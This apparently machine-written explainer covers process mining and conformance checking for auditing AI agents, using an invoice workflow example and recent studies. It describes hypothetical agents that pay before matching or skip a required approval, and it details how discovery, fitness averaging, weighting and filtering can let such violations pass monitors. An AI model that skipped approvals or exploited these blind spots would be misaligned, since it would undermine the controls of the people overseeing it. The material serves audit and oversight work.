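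The algorithm's failures on the ten-run log show why it is now mostly of historical interest. Because one run reversed matching (B) and payment (D), the algorithm makes them parallel, so the net allows either order. The net also gets stuck before E whenever a second approval (C) happens, so it cannot reproduce the three runs that include one. Deleting the faulty run does not help much, because the algorithm cannot represent a skipped activity. From the other nine runs it builds a net in which C is compulsory, and the six runs without C no longer fit.

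### The inductive miner

The inductive miner, which Leemans, Fahland and van der Aalst introduced in 2013, avoids getting stuck by building the model out of nested blocks. Each block is a sequence, a choice, a set of parallel activities or a loop. *Unlocking Non-Block-Structured Decisions* (2025) describes the method as recursive and top-down:

1. Build the directly-follows graph.
2. Look for a cut, which is a way to divide the activities into groups that form one of the four kinds of block. In a sequence cut, for example, paths lead from earlier groups to later ones but never back.
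3. Split every case along the cut, so that each group gets a smaller log of its own.
4. Repeat the process on each smaller log until only single activities remain.
5. If no cut exists, use a fall-through, which is a looser model that lets the recursion continue.

A common variant first removes rare arrows from the graph. According to *An Interdisciplinary Comparison of Sequence Modeling Methods for Next-Element Prediction* (2018), it drops any arrow whose count is below a chosen share of the number of cases. A 20% threshold removes the three arrows seen once in the ten-run log. The remaining arrows all lead forwards, so the miner finds a sequence cut that puts each activity in its own group. The smaller log for C contains a C from three runs and nothing from the other seven, so C becomes optional. The run A, D, B, E does not fit this order, so the miner leaves out one of its events and treats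 the gap as noise. The result is A, B, optional C, D, E, which is the approved workflow without its €10,000 rule.

If the miner keeps all the arrows, B → C → D → B forms a circle, and no sequence cut can separate those three activities. The first cut therefore gives A, then a group containing B, C and D, then E. The smaller log for that group has three sequences: B, D (six times); B, C, D (three times); and D, B (once). C occurs only after B and before D, so the activities do not qualify as parallel. They do not form a loop either, because C never comes directly after D or before B.

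The miner then needs a fall-through. A common one takes an activity that occurs exactly once in every case, such as B or D, and makes it parallel to the rest. If the miner takes B, the model lets the agent match the invoice at any time between A and E, including after the payment. If it takes D, the model also allows A, D, B, C, E, where the agent pays before getting the approval, which no run in the log did.

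The looser model results from the inductive miner's main advantage. *Process Discovery using Inductive Miner and Decomposition* (2016) explains that the basic version always produces a sound model that can generate every case in the log. If payment comes before matching in one case, the model has to allow that order.

### Fitness, model precision, generalisation and simplicity

Process miners judge a discovered model by four measures, which Deja (2026), in *tok*, lists as standard:

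- **Fitness:** how much of the recorded behaviour the model can reproduce, from 0 to 1
- **Model precision:** how little behaviour the model allows beyond what was recorded
- **Generalisation:** how well the model allows valid cases that the log happens not to contain
- **Simplicity:** how small and readable the model is

A model can score very well on one measure and still be useless. The "flower model" allows any activity at any time, any number of times. *Striking a new balance in accuracy and simplicity* (2021) gives it as the inductive miner's last resort and notes that it fits any log made up of the same activities. A flower model of activities A to E therefore has perfect fitness. But it allows 5⁴ = 625 sequences of four activities, and the ten-run log contains only two of them, so its model precision is very low.

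A list of the three recorded sequences has the opposite problem. Its fitness and model precision are perfect, but it generalises badly. For example, it would reject a run in which an agent obtained the second approval twice.

| Model | Complete sequences it allows | Runs it reproduces, out of ten | Allows payment before matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha algorithm | 2 | 7 | Yes |
| Inductive miner, rare arrows removed | 2 | 9 | No |
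| Inductive miner, all arrows kept, B parallel | 5 | 10 | Yes |
| List of recorded sequences | 3 | 10 | Yes |
| Flower model | Unlimited | 10 | Yes |

Every model that reproduces all ten runs allows the violation, because one of those runs contains it. So an auditor who chose the model with the highest fitness would choose one that accepts the faulty run.

### Why common behaviour is not approved behaviour

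The filtered model resembles the approved workflow only because most runs followed it. If the agent had paid before matching in nine of the ten runs, the same filter would have removed the correct order and kept the wrong one. Until someone with authority over the procedure adopts it, a discovered model only describes what agents did.

Filtering can also remove a step that is rarely required. Suppose only one of the ten invoices had been above €10,000. The arrows B → C and C → D would each have a count of one, so filtering could remove the second approval from the model. An audit against that model would flag the one agent that obtained the approval.

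The auditor should therefore keep a list of the arrows that the filter removed and the runs they came from. In the ten-run log, all three came from the run that paid too early. But checking this list only finds rare violations. If one of the six invoices that went through A, B, D, E was for €14,000, the agent skipped a compulsory approval, and the list would miss it because that path is the most common in the log.

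### Finite-state machines from agent runs

Tests on real agent runs show similar problems. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built a finite-state machine from each of 12 public datasets of AI agents doing work such as coding, web browsing and customer service. A finite-state machine is a diagram of states and the permitted moves between them. Here, each state represents the most recent activity, so the machine is essentially a directly-follows graph with a start state. The method drops any move seen only once, unless it is the only way out of a state.

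The machines had between 7 and 43 states. The researchers built them from 80% of the runs and tested them on the rest, where they could follow at least 99.7% of the steps on average. But this fitness score predicted whether a run had succeeded no better than chance. Its AUROC was about 0.50, meaning it ranked a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one about half the time. The AUROC was as high as 0.94 for predictions based on details such as the error rate in each state and how unusual each move was.

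Skipped steps were often harder to detect than extra or swapped ones. When the researchers deleted one activity from a run, the machines rejected between 61% and 98% of the altered runs, depending on the dataset. They rejected at least 90% of runs with insertions or swaps of neighbouring activities. In the invoice example, deleting C from A, B, C, D, E would go undetected because A, B, D, E is also a normal run. The machines also accept any run that stops early, so they would pass an agent that posts a payment and never files the record.

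Cho and colleagues compared their machines with standard discovery algorithms. The inductive miner had almost perfect fitness on these datasets, but its model precision was only 0.10 to 0.46. The alpha algorithm's fitness was 0.05 to 0.63. Another algorithm normally learns from both valid and invalid examples. Given only recorded runs, it merged everything into a single state that accepts any sequence, which is the flower model again, with perfect fitness and no precision.

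The inputs were mostly names of tool calls and actions. Even for AgentNet, a set of 5,000 desktop runs, the activities were operations such as "click" and "hotkey", with no information from the screen. The runs contained 3,965 different sequences, so an unusual sequence at this level of detail is hardly suspicious. An auditor would need to use the screenshots to name the activities before running discovery.

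### Order, dependency and permission

Even when activities are named, two steps can be next to each other in a log without either depending on the other. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) presents a system that turns repeated agent runs into a mostly fixed workflow. The system takes tool calls and their arguments as input, not screens. It treats a call as dependent on an earlier one only if the later call uses a value that must have come from the earlier one.

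El Yadouni and Li tested this idea on 3,350 synthetic dialogues about travel. Only 58% of pairs of neighbouring calls were true dependencies. Filtering by frequency, which kept only the pairs that recurred in at least 60% of similar dialogues, raised this only to 62%. A simple program that linked each value to an earlier call that could have supplied it reached 93%, although most of its accuracy came from choosing the most recent such call.

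Data dependencies are still not enough for an audit. If a payment form does not ask for an approval code, the payment (activity D) uses no value from the approval (activity C). A workflow built only from data dependencies would then allow them in either order, even though the company requires the approval first.

The system also had to handle runs that took different paths. In three runs, an agent requested money through the payment app Venmo, making 34 calls in total. The compiled workflow needed 11. El Yadouni and Li then tested the workflow on each run, allowing it only the ways of finding a recipient that appeared in the other two. It passed 15 of 21 checks. The failures all came from one run, whose recipient was in the phone's contacts but not in the Venmo friend list. Neither of the other runs had used the contacts, so the workflow stopped without requesting any money. For another task,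 the system produced no workflow because the runs did not show whether the agent should add songs to a playlist or remove them.

El Yadouni and Li first claimed that the Venmo workflow needed both ways of finding a recipient. When they ran the alternatives, the phone's contacts alone worked in all three cases. The recordings showed which path each agent took, but not which other paths would have worked or which paths a company permits.

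Bala, Fournier and colleagues (2026) encountered a related problem when they used discovered models to specify new agents in *Using Process Mining to Generate AI Agents from Software Engineering Process Records*. Their data were 21,488 GitHub events from eight years of work on Commitizen, an open-source software project. These events were actions by people and bots, such as opening or closing an issue, rather than agents' tool calls or screen recordings. The researchers built directly-follows graphs with a frequency filter of about 2%, used the inductive miner to produce BPMN diagrams, and mined Declare rules with a minimum support of 50%.

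Language models helped turn the results into agent specifications, and ten people at a university rated four of these specifications. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for how clearly the specifications described the agent's tasks, but 2 for how clearly they described when the agent could act alone and when it had to wait for a human. An auditor of the invoice agent would care most about when it needs to wait for a human.

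Mining rules by frequency can lose an approval requirement, as the ten-run log shows. If a rule must hold in at least half the runs, the miner keeps "D only after B", which nine runs follow, and drops "D only after C", which only three follow. The correct rule requires C only above €10,000, and the miner cannot find it in a log without amounts.

A discovered model can still show an auditor where to test. In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built directly-follows graphs from chat messages, without tool calls or screens. The graph for an airline's customer service agent had 46 activities and 54 arrows. It included a step where the agent asks for confirmation before cancelling a booking, so a test could check whether the agent would cancel without confirmation. Across four agents, the tests covered an average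 of 38.8 to 46.0 different checks per agent. They covered 2.0 to 7.0 fewer when the researchers gave the test generator a summary of the graph instead of specific places in it. An auditor could find the approval step in a discovered invoice model, refuse approval for a test invoice, and see whether the agent pays anyway.

### Discovery from screens

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) collected screenshots as well as actions from 48 sessions by people and 64 by AI agents on the same 16 tasks. Their software divides a session wherever the pixels change sharply between consecutive screenshots. A vision-language model then merges neighbouring pieces that belong together into steps and describes the goal of each step.

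The method described most steps plausibly. In the agents' sessions, Claude Sonnet 3.7, used as an automated judge, found that the actions matched the stated goal in 95.6% of steps and that 98.1% of steps were distinct from their neighbours. The same model had merged and described the steps, so the scores may be too generous. People who checked its judgments agreed with them substantially, but not completely.

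Each of these workflows describes a single session. Wang and colleagues compared the workflows in pairs, counting how many steps matched and how many of those were in the same order, but did not combine them into a model of the allowed sequences. To build one, an auditor would have to give equivalent steps the same name in every run, and a few labelling mistakes could change the model. If a labeller swapped B and D in one correct run, the directly-follows graph would gain the same three arrows that it gained from the agent that actually paid too early.

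The agents also wrote programs for almost every task, even when they could have used the graphical interface. If an agent matches invoices with a script, the screenshots may show only a terminal window. A process model discovered from those screenshots could then leave out the matching step, although the agent performed it every time.

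## Comparing a run with the approved model

The agent that performed A, D, B, E on a €14,000 invoice made two mistakes. It paid (D) before matching the invoice to the purchase order (B), and it skipped the second approval (C). A program that checks thousands of runs for such mistakes needs an exact method, and process miners mainly use token replay, alignment and rule checking. These methods give this run different scores, and token replay finds only one of the two mistakes.

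### Token replay

In *Conformance Checking of Processes Based on Monitoring Real Behavior*, Rozinat and van der Aalst describe a method called token replay. A program takes the recorded activities in order and fires the matching transitions in the workflow's Petri net. If a transition lacks a token it needs, the program adds one, counts it as missing and continues. It also counts the tokens produced, consumed and left in the net at the end.

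At €14,000, "skip C" cannot fire, so the net is a straight line from "start" to "end".

| Step | What happens in the net | Produced | Consumed | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin | The program puts a token in "start" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A | The token moves from "start" to "opened" | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| D | "Cleared" is empty, so the program supplies a token, which D moves to "paid" | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | The first token moves from "opened" to "matched" | 4 | 3 | 1 |
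| E | The second token moves from "paid" to "end" | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Finish | The program removes the token from "end" | 5 | 5 | 1 |

One token remains in "matched". With p produced, c consumed, m missing and r remaining tokens, the fitness is

½ (1 − m/c) + ½ (1 − r/p) = ½ (1 − 1/5) + ½ (1 − 1/5) = 0.8

The replay correctly locates the missing approval, since the program had to supply a token just after C and a token was left just before C. But it doesn't show that the payment came before the matching. An agent that performed A, B, D, E on the same invoice would get the same four counts, with the missing and remaining tokens in the same places. This is because, once the program has supplied a token for the payment, the original token stays in "opened" until B uses it, however late that is.

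*A Novel Token-Based Replay Technique to Speed Up Conformance Checking* (Berti and van der Aalst, 2020) describes token replay as the former standard method. Analysts switched to alignments, which give better diagnoses but take much longer to compute on long cases. For a simple net like this one, replay is still a good first filter, because a run with no missing or remaining tokens fits the model and needs no further comparison.

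### Alignment

An alignment pairs the recorded run with a complete sequence that the model allows. It consists of three kinds of move:

- **Synchronous move:** the run and the model both perform the activity.
- **Log move:** the run contains an activity that the model does not allow at that point.
- **Model move:** the model requires an activity that the run lacks at that point.

The standard cost function assigns 0 to synchronous moves and 1 to all others, except that moves on silent transitions such as "skip C" also get 0 because nobody could have recorded them. An optimal alignment has the lowest total cost.

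For A, D, B, E the lowest cost is 3, and two alignments achieve it. A dash marks the side that does not move.

| First alignment | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | A | D | B | – | – | E |
| Model | A | – | B | C | D | E |

| Second alignment | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | A | – | – | D | B | E |
| Model | A | B | C | D | – | E |

In the first alignment, the agent made a payment it should not have made, then skipped the approval and payment that should have followed the matching. In the second, it skipped the matching and the approval, paid at the right stage, and later did matching that the workflow did not call for. A reader who saw only the first might conclude that the supplier had not been paid.

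Ties between optimal alignments are common, and many are harmless. In an example from *DeepAlign* (2019), the run has an x where the model has a d. The two optimal alignments contain the same moves and differ only in whether the x or the d comes first. Raun and Awad (2022), in *I Will Survive*, warn that the interpretation can be arbitrary when tied alignments contain different moves. An audit tool should therefore show all the optimal alignments, or at least report that others exist.

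It can also combine moves. In the first alignment, D appears once as a log move and once as a model move, so the payment happened in the wrong place. In the second, the same is true of B. Both alignments therefore describe two faults: B and D are in the wrong order, and C is missing. The cost is 3 because alignments can only insert and delete activities, so the swap takes two moves and the missing C takes one.

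To turn the cost into a fitness score, the program divides it by the cost of the worst case, in which the run and the model have nothing in common. All four recorded activities would then be log moves, and all five activities in the shortest allowed sequence would be model moves:

fitness = 1 − 3 / (4 + 5) = 0.67

### Rule checking

A rule checker tests the run against each rule separately. For the €14,000 invoice, the rules might be these:

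| Rule | Result for A, D, B, E |
|---|---|
| B only after A | Kept |
| C only after B | Untested, because C never happens |
| D only after B | Broken |
| Above €10,000, D only after C | Broken |
| E only after D | Kept |
| D at most once | Kept |
| Every A is eventually followed by E | Kept |

The two broken rules correspond exactly to the two faults, and a manager can read the result without learning what a model move is.

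A score based on the number of rules is fairly arbitrary, though, because it depends on which rules are chosen. Van der Aalst and Carmona's handbook calls this a limitation. Here the run satisfies five of the seven rules, counting the untested one as satisfied, for a score of 0.71. If the company added the rule "every case above €10,000 contains C", the missing approval would break two rules instead of one, and the score would fall to 0.63 even though the agent had done nothing different.

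Some rules apply only to certain requests, so *ContractEval* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) first works out which obligations are active for a request and then matches them with the evidence. It reports omissions, wrong branches, ordering errors and extra actions as separate failures. Given correct graphs of the expected and observed steps, the method found and located every failure the researchers had planted. It was less reliable when a language model had to extract the graphs.

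### When the model lacks the amount

If the modeller leaves out the €10,000 condition, C becomes optional for every invoice, and the model allows A, B, D, E as well as A, B, C, D, E. The shorter sequence is now the closest match to A, D, B, E. The only remaining fault is the order of B and D, so the number of mismatches falls from 3 to 2. The worst case falls from 9 to 8 because the shortest allowed sequence now has four activities, and the fitness rises to 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

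The agent's work has not improved, but the missing approval has disappeared from the check. The effect is worse for an agent that gets the order right:

| Run on a €14,000 invoice | Second approval in the model | Token replay | Alignment | Rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, D, B, E | Compulsory | 0.80 | 0.67 | 2 |
| A, D, B, E | Optional | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1 |
| A, B, D, E | Compulsory | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1 |
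| A, B, D, E | Optional | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

In the last row, all three methods give a perfect score to an agent that paid €14,000 without a second approval. In the first two rows, the replay score stays the same, although the model has lost a control.

Alizadeh and colleagues point out that checking only the steps, or only the use of data, can leave incidents undetected or lead to the wrong diagnosis. One remedy is to compare the steps first and the data afterwards. For the run A, B, D, E, the first stage would select "skip C", which carries no penalty, and the second would show that €14,000 does not meet the condition for skipping C.

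Newer methods weigh steps and data together, so the penalties for each kind of deviation must be set carefully. If a wrong value has a lower penalty than a missing activity, the method selects the explanation with the lowest penalty, which is that the agent took the right route and the amount is wrong. The auditor would then receive a report of a data error when an approval was missing. When the amount comes from the invoice itself, the auditor can prevent this by treating the amount as fixed.

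### Finding the cheapest alignment

With five activities, a person can find the optimal alignments by hand. For longer runs, a program treats the problem as a shortest-path search. It represents the recorded run as a second Petri net, a straight line through A, D, B and E, and combines it with the workflow net. Schwanen and van der Aalst (2026), in *Computational Complexity of Alignments*, call the combination the synchronous product.

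Each state of the product records how far the program has read through the run and where the workflow's token is. The run has five possible positions and the net has six places, so the product has 30 states. A log move advances only the run, a model move advances only the workflow, and a synchronous move advances both. Every path from the first state to the last is an alignment.

*A Scalable and Near-Optimal Conformance Checking Approach for Long Traces* (2024) describes A*, the usual search method. For each state it reaches, the program adds the penalty so far to a lower bound on the penalty still to come, then continues from the state with the smallest sum. A simple lower bound is the number of remaining activities in the run or the model that have no match in the other.

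At the start of the invoice case, the program has three options:

| First move | Cost so far | Activities without a partner | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous move on A | 0 | C | 1 |
| Log move on A | 1 | A, C | 3 |
| Model move on A | 1 | A, C | 3 |

The program therefore pairs the two As and continues from there. The bound is too low, since the final cost will be 3, but that only makes the search longer. A bound that was too high could make the program miss the best alignment.

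The search becomes difficult when a model allows many activities in parallel. If 20 activities can happen in any order, each may or may not have happened yet, so the net alone has 2²⁰ states, more than a million. Schwanen and van der Aalst proved how hard the problem is for different kinds of model:

| Kind of model | Difficulty of finding an optimal alignment |
|---|---|
| Sound nets with a single token, which have sequences, choices and loops but nothing in parallel | Polynomial time |
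| Process trees, which consist of nested blocks, if each activity appears only once | Polynomial time |
| Process trees in general | NP-complete |
| Sound workflow nets with at most one token in a place | PSPACE-complete |

In the first two rows, computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. No method can guarantee this for an NP-complete problem unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard, and probably harder. The last row shows that a model can pass the soundness check and still be very hard to compare with a run.

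The invoice net belongs in the first row, so its alignments are easy to compute. They would stay easy to compute if the company allowed matching and approval in parallel, because each activity would still appear only once. These results concern the worst case, and a program may handle many models from the harder classes quickly. But the results give modellers a reason to avoid unnecessary parallel branches and to use different names for steps that differ, such as a first match and a later recheck.

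For very long runs, *A Scalable and Near-Optimal Conformance Checking Approach for Long Traces* divides the run into pieces and aligns them one after another, taking the whole process into account. This saves time but may not find the lowest-cost alignment. An auditor can tolerate this error because an approximate alignment never has a lower cost than the optimal one, so a run that deviates cannot get a cost of 0 if every deviation has a cost. A correct run can look faulty, however, so the auditor should repeat the comparison with an exact search before concluding that the agent deviated.

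### Weighting deviations by harm

Under the standard costs, skipping the second approval is no worse than looking at the purchase order twice. An auditor can choose other costs. *Conformance Checking over Uncertain Event Data* (2020) gives a hospital example, in which a patient leaving without an official discharge may do more damage than an unauthorised laboratory test. Schwanen and van der Aalst mention cost functions that treat some activities as milestones and assign a very large penalty for skipping them.

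Suppose that the auditor sets the cost of a missing C at 10 and of any log or model move on D at 5, and leaves the others at 1. The two alignments of A, D, B, E no longer tie:

| | Moves that cost something | Total |
|---|---|---|
| First alignment | Log move on D (5), model move on C (10), model move on D (5) | 20 |
| Second alignment | Model move on B (1), model move on C (10), log move on B (1) | 12 |

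The program will now report only the second alignment, in which the agent skipped the matching and did it later. The auditor gave payment errors a higher weight because they matter most. But the program searches for the alignment with the lowest total weight, so it avoids heavily weighted moves whenever it can, and its explanation contains no payment error. The auditor should therefore identify the deviations first and then use the weights to rank them. The report should still state that the payment came before the matching.

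The weighted fitness is also less alarming than it should be. The worst case now totals 26 (8 for the run and 18 for the model), so the score is 1 − 12/26 = 0.54. Weighting the approval ten times as heavily lowers the score only from 0.67 to 0.54, because the weight also increases the worst case.

Elkoussy and Perez put weights on rules instead. Their compliance score is

1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all the rules)

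If "D only after C" has a weight of 10, "D only after B" has 5, and the other five rules have 1 each, then the run A, D, B, E scores 1 − 15/20 = 0.25. Elkoussy and Perez chose their weights so that a single early arithmetic error would not ruin the score. That makes sense for training a model, where partial success needs credit, but in an audit one error should sometimes be enough to ruin the score.

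Some deviations are matters of degree. *Towards Multi-perspective conformance checking with fuzzy sets* (2020) gives deviations a penalty that grows with their size, instead of judging behavior only as "right" or "wrong". If an approval is valid for 30 days, an agent that relies on one from 31 days ago has probably done less harm than one that relies on an approval from last year. Both agents have broken the rule, so the report should include both deviations and use the penalty to indicate how urgently somebody should investigate each one.

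Averages hide serious deviations even more effectively than weights do. Rehse and colleagues explain that the fitness of a whole log is the average over its sequences, weighted by how often each occurs. Imagine two logs, each with 1,000 invoices above €10,000:

| Log | Fitness |
|---|---|
| 999 correct runs, and one that goes A, D, B, E | 0.9997 |
| 900 correct runs, and 100 in which the agent looks at the purchase order twice | 0.991 |

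The log with the unapproved payment has the higher score. Sorting the deviations by frequency has the same weakness, and van der Aalst and Carmona's handbook notes that this ranking may not match what matters to the business. The safest approach is to list the rules that no run may break, fail every run that breaks one, and use the average only to describe how orderly the rest of the work is.

### Retries, corrected mistakes and detours

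If the log counts both a failed click on "Post payment" and the successful one as D, the sequence is A, B, C, D, D, E, with one log move and a fitness of 1 − 1/11 = 0.91. An agent that pays the supplier twice gets the same sequence and score, so only completed payments should count as D.

Failed attempts belong in the report. If an agent clicks "Post payment" before the approval and the accounting program blocks it, the company has made no unapproved payment. But the agent tried to make one, and a program with weaker controls might have allowed the payment.

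Correcting a mistake adds steps to the log. If an agent pays €41,000 instead of the approved €14,000, reverses the payment (R) and then pays the correct amount, the sequence is A, B, C, D, R, D, E. The reversal and one of the payments are log moves, so the alignment cost is 2 whichever payment the program treats as the extra one. It should be the first, because that amount was not approved.

The timing of a correction determines whether it repairs the deviation. If an agent ticks "matched" on the wrong purchase order and fixes this before paying, the check has still served its purpose. If it obtains the second approval an hour after the payment, the sequence is A, B, D, C, E, and the second approver had no chance to stop the payment. The late approval may show that the payment was legitimate, but the audit should still count the rule as broken.

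An auditor can allow harmless detours by setting the penalty for a log move to 0 for named activities, such as reopening the purchase order or reading a help page. Activities labeled "other" should keep their penalty, since they may include a change of bank details.

Another way to deal with a deviation is to change the model. Van der Aalst and Carmona's handbook describes model repair, which adds a step or loop in response to a log move and makes a required step optional in response to a model move. A loop for reversed payments might be sensible. But if a program repaired the invoice model using the run A, D, B, E, it could make the second approval optional, and the next audit would pass every agent that skipped it.

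The handbook also describes log repair, which assumes that the model is right and corrects the log to match it. In this case the repaired log would contain a second approval that nobody gave. That might be acceptable for estimating average processing times, but an auditor has to work from the original log.

### Checking during the run

All these comparisons start after the agent has finished, when the money may be gone. A program can run them as each activity arrives, but the sequence is then incomplete. After A, an ordinary alignment would count B, C, D and E as missing, although the agent has done nothing wrong.

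Raun and Awad explain the usual solution, a prefix-alignment, which compares the activities so far with the beginning of an allowed sequence. The table shows both costs for the €14,000 invoice:

| Activities so far | Cost of a full alignment | Cost of a prefix-alignment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
| A, D | 3 | 1 |
| A, D, B | 4 | 1 |
| A, D, B, E | 3 | 2 |

The cost of the full alignment goes up and down during the run and means little until the run is over. The prefix-alignment cost rises from 0 to 1 at the payment, where the agent first deviates. At the end of the run, the prefix-alignment is too lenient, because it treats D and E as extra activities, as if the approval and the real payment could still come. The program should therefore switch to the full alignment once the run has finished.

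Rules have the same difficulty with unfinished runs. A monitor can describe it with four verdicts, which van der Aalst and Carmona's handbook takes from research on checking software while it runs:

- **Permanently satisfied:** nothing the agent does later can break the rule.
- **Currently satisfied:** the agent has kept the rule so far but could still break it.
- **Currently violated:** the rule is unfulfilled, but the agent could still fulfil it.
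- **Permanently violated:** nothing the agent does later can repair the breach.

After the agent opens the invoice (A), the rule "D only after B" is currently satisfied. If B comes next, the rule becomes permanently satisfied. In the run A, D, B, E, the payment (D) comes next instead, so the rule becomes permanently violated. The rule "every A is eventually followed by E" is currently violated from when the agent opens the invoice until it files the record (E), so an alarm for current violations would go off for every invoice.

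A monitor that considers several rules together can sometimes raise the alarm earlier than one that checks each rule separately. In the handbook's example, a university applicant must pre-enrol immediately after paying a fee and may pre-enrol only once. If the applicant pays a second time, neither rule is permanently violated yet, but nothing that follows can satisfy both. The same problem would arise if a company required a new payment after every reversal but allowed only one payment. An agent that reversed a payment would then have to break one of the rules, and the fault would lie with the rules rather than the agent.

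The monitor also needs a way to detect when a case is over. A case can continue after the agent's session ends, since an agent may request an approval on Friday and pay on Monday. The handbook lists detecting the end of a case among the unsolved problems of online checking. A company could set a deadline, such as five working days, after which an unfiled invoice counts as a violation.

When many cases are open at once, a rule has to match each action with the approval for the same object. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses a logic that can express this requirement for irreversible actions on any object. An existing program, MonPoly, checks such rules on a stream of events. If an agent has approval for invoice 2051 but pays invoice 2052, MonPoly reports a violation. The plain rule "D only after C" would be satisfied because an approval came before the payment.

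Speed matters more when a company has thousands of cases open. Raun and Awad's algorithm stores a sample of the allowed sequences as a tree, where sequences with the same beginning share a branch. In some tests it was ten times as fast as the leading method for prefix-alignments, and in extreme cases about a thousand times as fast. It is approximate, and it can save memory by letting old cases decay. An auditor would have to set a long decay time, because a monitor that no longer had a record of last month's approval could raise a false alarm about today's payment.

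A monitor can prevent a violation only if it checks the action before the agent performs it. Elkoussy and Perez do this for agents that call tools by name. Their program adds the proposed call to the record so far and tests the rules it can already decide. It tests rules about what must eventually happen only at the end of the run. Each enforceable rule has a severity level, which determines whether the program logs the violation, gives the agent feedback or blocks the call.

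One experiment compared two ways of intervening with seven language models on artificial procedures. In the first, the program blocked the call and warned the agent, but allowed the same call if the agent repeated it. This improved compliance for five of the models, while two strong models did slightly worse. In the second, the program ended the run after three violations of the same rule. Four of the models did worse with this method than with the first or with no intervention, because an agent cannot correct its mistake after its run has ended.

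The models rarely persisted with a blocked call, but even rare cases are too many for a €14,000 payment, so the block should hold until somebody approves the payment. Blocking is also harder with a computer-use agent, because the monitor has to work out from the screen whether a click will post a payment, and for which invoice, before allowing it.

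## Checking runs with uncertain activity labels

Token replay, alignment and rule checking all treat the labels in the event log as correct. If a labeller is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets every label right in a run with 20 labels is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To raise that chance to 95%, the labeller would have to be right about 99.7% of the time.

Many labelling errors, such as mistaking one help page for another, don't affect the verdict, but a mistake about the second approval can reverse it. Suppose an agent handles a €14,000 invoice and the logged events are labelled A, B, ?, D, E. The third event added a line to the invoice's history. The labeller assigns a probability of 0.7 that this line is the second approval (C) and 0.3 that it is an irrelevant comment.

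| Possible reading | Probability | Alignment cost | Second approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 0.7 | 0 | Present |
| A, B, comment, D, E | 0.3 | 2 | Missing |

The reading with the comment has an alignment cost of 2 because it needs a log move for the comment and a model move for the missing C. The lowest possible cost is 0 and the highest is 2. The approval is missing with probability 0.3, so the expected cost is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.6.

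If the labeller writes only its most likely label to the log, the logged run conforms fully and the audit passes it. The log would look the same if the probability of C had been 0.99. If the probabilities are accurate, about 30 of 100 runs like this one would lack the approval, and the audit would pass them all.

The most likely reading of a whole run can have a probability below 0.5. *Ranking the Top-K Realizations of Stochastically Known Event Logs* (Lepsien, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2024) gives a hospital example. A doctor's notes record either light pain (probability 0.7) or severe pain (0.3), followed by a prescription for either ibuprofen (0.6) or opiates (0.4). The most likely combination, light pain and ibuprofen, has a probability of 0.42 and raises no concern. Opiates for light pain (0.28) and ibuprofen for severe pain (0.18) both suggest a breach of the rules, and together they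 have a probability of 0.46.

### Uncertain and stochastically known logs

*Mining Uncertain Event Data in Process Mining* (Pegoraro and van der Aalst, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of uncertain log. Under strong uncertainty, the log lists the possible values, such as {C, comment}, without their probabilities. Under weak uncertainty, it also includes the probabilities. If a time is uncertain, the log gives an interval. An event is "indeterminate" if the log contains it but it may not have happened.

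*Uncertain Process Data with Probabilistic Knowledge* (Cohen and Gal, 2021) calls a log with probabilities "stochastically known". Such a log is easy to produce from video or screenshots, because a neural network that classifies activities usually calculates a probability for each activity before selecting one. Cohen and Gal point out that replacing the probabilities with a set of possible activities loses information. For example, the set {C, comment} is the same whether the approval has a probability of 0.7 or 0.001.

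Shortening the list of labels loses information too. Pegoraro and colleagues suggest keeping the three most likely labels for each event in SnapLog's logs and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. If the three have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, they become 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, and the 0.2 that belonged to other activities disappears. On the brownie videos, SnapLog's top three labels included the right one about 90% of the time. At that rate, a run with five events would keep all five right labels only 59% of the time if the errors were independent. Assigning the leftover probability to "other" is safer than rescaling.

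### Lower and upper bounds

Pegoraro and van der Aalst's method works with sets of possibilities. If R is the set of possible readings of a run and δ(r) is the cost of the best alignment for reading r, the bounds are

δ_min = min δ(r) and δ_max = max δ(r), over all r in R

The obvious way to calculate them is to align every reading, but a run with 20 events and two possible labels for each has more than a million readings. *Conformance Checking over Uncertain Event Data* describes a faster way to find the lower bound. This method replaces the straight-line Petri net of an ordinary alignment with a "behaviour net", which can produce every reading of the run and nothing else:

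1. Draw an arrow from one event to another if the first certainly happened earlier, and remove arrows that longer paths make redundant.
2. Turn each event into a choice between transitions, one for each possible label. An indeterminate event also gets a silent transition, so that the net can skip it.
3. Combine the behaviour net with the workflow net and search for the cheapest path.

In the behaviour net for A, B, ?, D, E, the third step can be either C or the comment. The search selects C and returns a cost of 0.

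In tests with 20-transition workflow nets and all three kinds of uncertainty, aligning every reading took about a thousand times as long as the shortcut. However, the shortcut finds only the best case. Finding the worst case, which matters more to an auditor, still requires checking every reading, and the researchers leave a faster method to future work. Checking every reading is manageable for short cases, since five events with three possible labels each have at most 243 readings.

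The researchers also measured the gap between the bounds in simulated logs of 100 cases. They introduced deviations into 30% of the events, then made a growing share of events uncertain. With no uncertainty, the bounds were equal. When they made 16% of events indeterminate in logs with duplicated events, the lower bound fell by 30.61%, because the search could skip the duplicates. Uncertain labels raised the upper bound but hardly changed the lower one, because the researchers chose the extra labels at random and these rarely matched what the workflow required. A real labeller is more likely to confuse similar activities, such as an approval and a request for approval, so its errors could reduce the lower bound much more.

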